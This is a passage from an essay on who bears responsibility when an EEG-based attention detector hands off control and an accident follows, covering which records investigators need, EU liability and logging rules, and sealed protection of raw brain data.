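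People should be held responsible for the accident to the extent that they could have prevented it. Blaming the controller would be fair only if they knew about the handoff and had a working way to reverse it and enough time to use it. The employer should answer for the thresholds it set and for relying on a detector in conditions it wasn't tested in, and the manufacturer for errors that it hid or should have found. This fits the tracing condition described at the start, which requires someone in the chain who could understand what the system might do.

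The right records could settle many of these questions:

| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Was the signal bad, or did the detector misread a good one? | Raw EEG and the signal-quality checks, as well as the final score |
| Did the control rule work as intended? | Software version, baseline, thresholds and who last changed them |
| Did the controller know about the handoff? | What the screen showed, what sounded and any acknowledgement |
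| Could the controller have reversed it? | Every attempt to refuse or override, and how quickly the system responded |
| What was the controller attending to? | Eye tracking, radio recordings and commands |
| Had anyone seen the problem before? | Earlier false alarms, misses and suspensions |

All of these records need a common clock, because ten seconds could determine whether the controller had time to act. Raw EEG matters because the score alone can't show whether a clenched jaw caused a high reading. It also takes little storage, since four electrodes sampled 256 times a second at two bytes per sample produce about 7 megabytes an hour.

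EU law will make such records more important. From 9 December 2026, new product liability rules will treat software as a product. If a manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court may presume that the product was defective. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to generate logs automatically, and the organisations using them to keep those logs for at least six months. An accident investigation can easily take longer, so automatic deletion should stop after an accident.

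An employer could misuse the same records that would clear a controller. Cockpit voice recorders raise the same conflict in aviation, and international rules restrict the use of their recordings outside a safety investigation. Raw brain recordings could have similar protection, sealed so that only independent investigators can open them after an accident or serious incident. The employer would still receive reports on the detector's faults, without any individual's readings.

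Even a complete log cannot prove that a controller was inattentive, because of the doubts raised earlier about low readings and false alarms. Prosecutors or managers may still give a precise number more weight than the controller's own account, so the rules for access to the stored data should also forbid treating a reading by itself as evidence of negligence.
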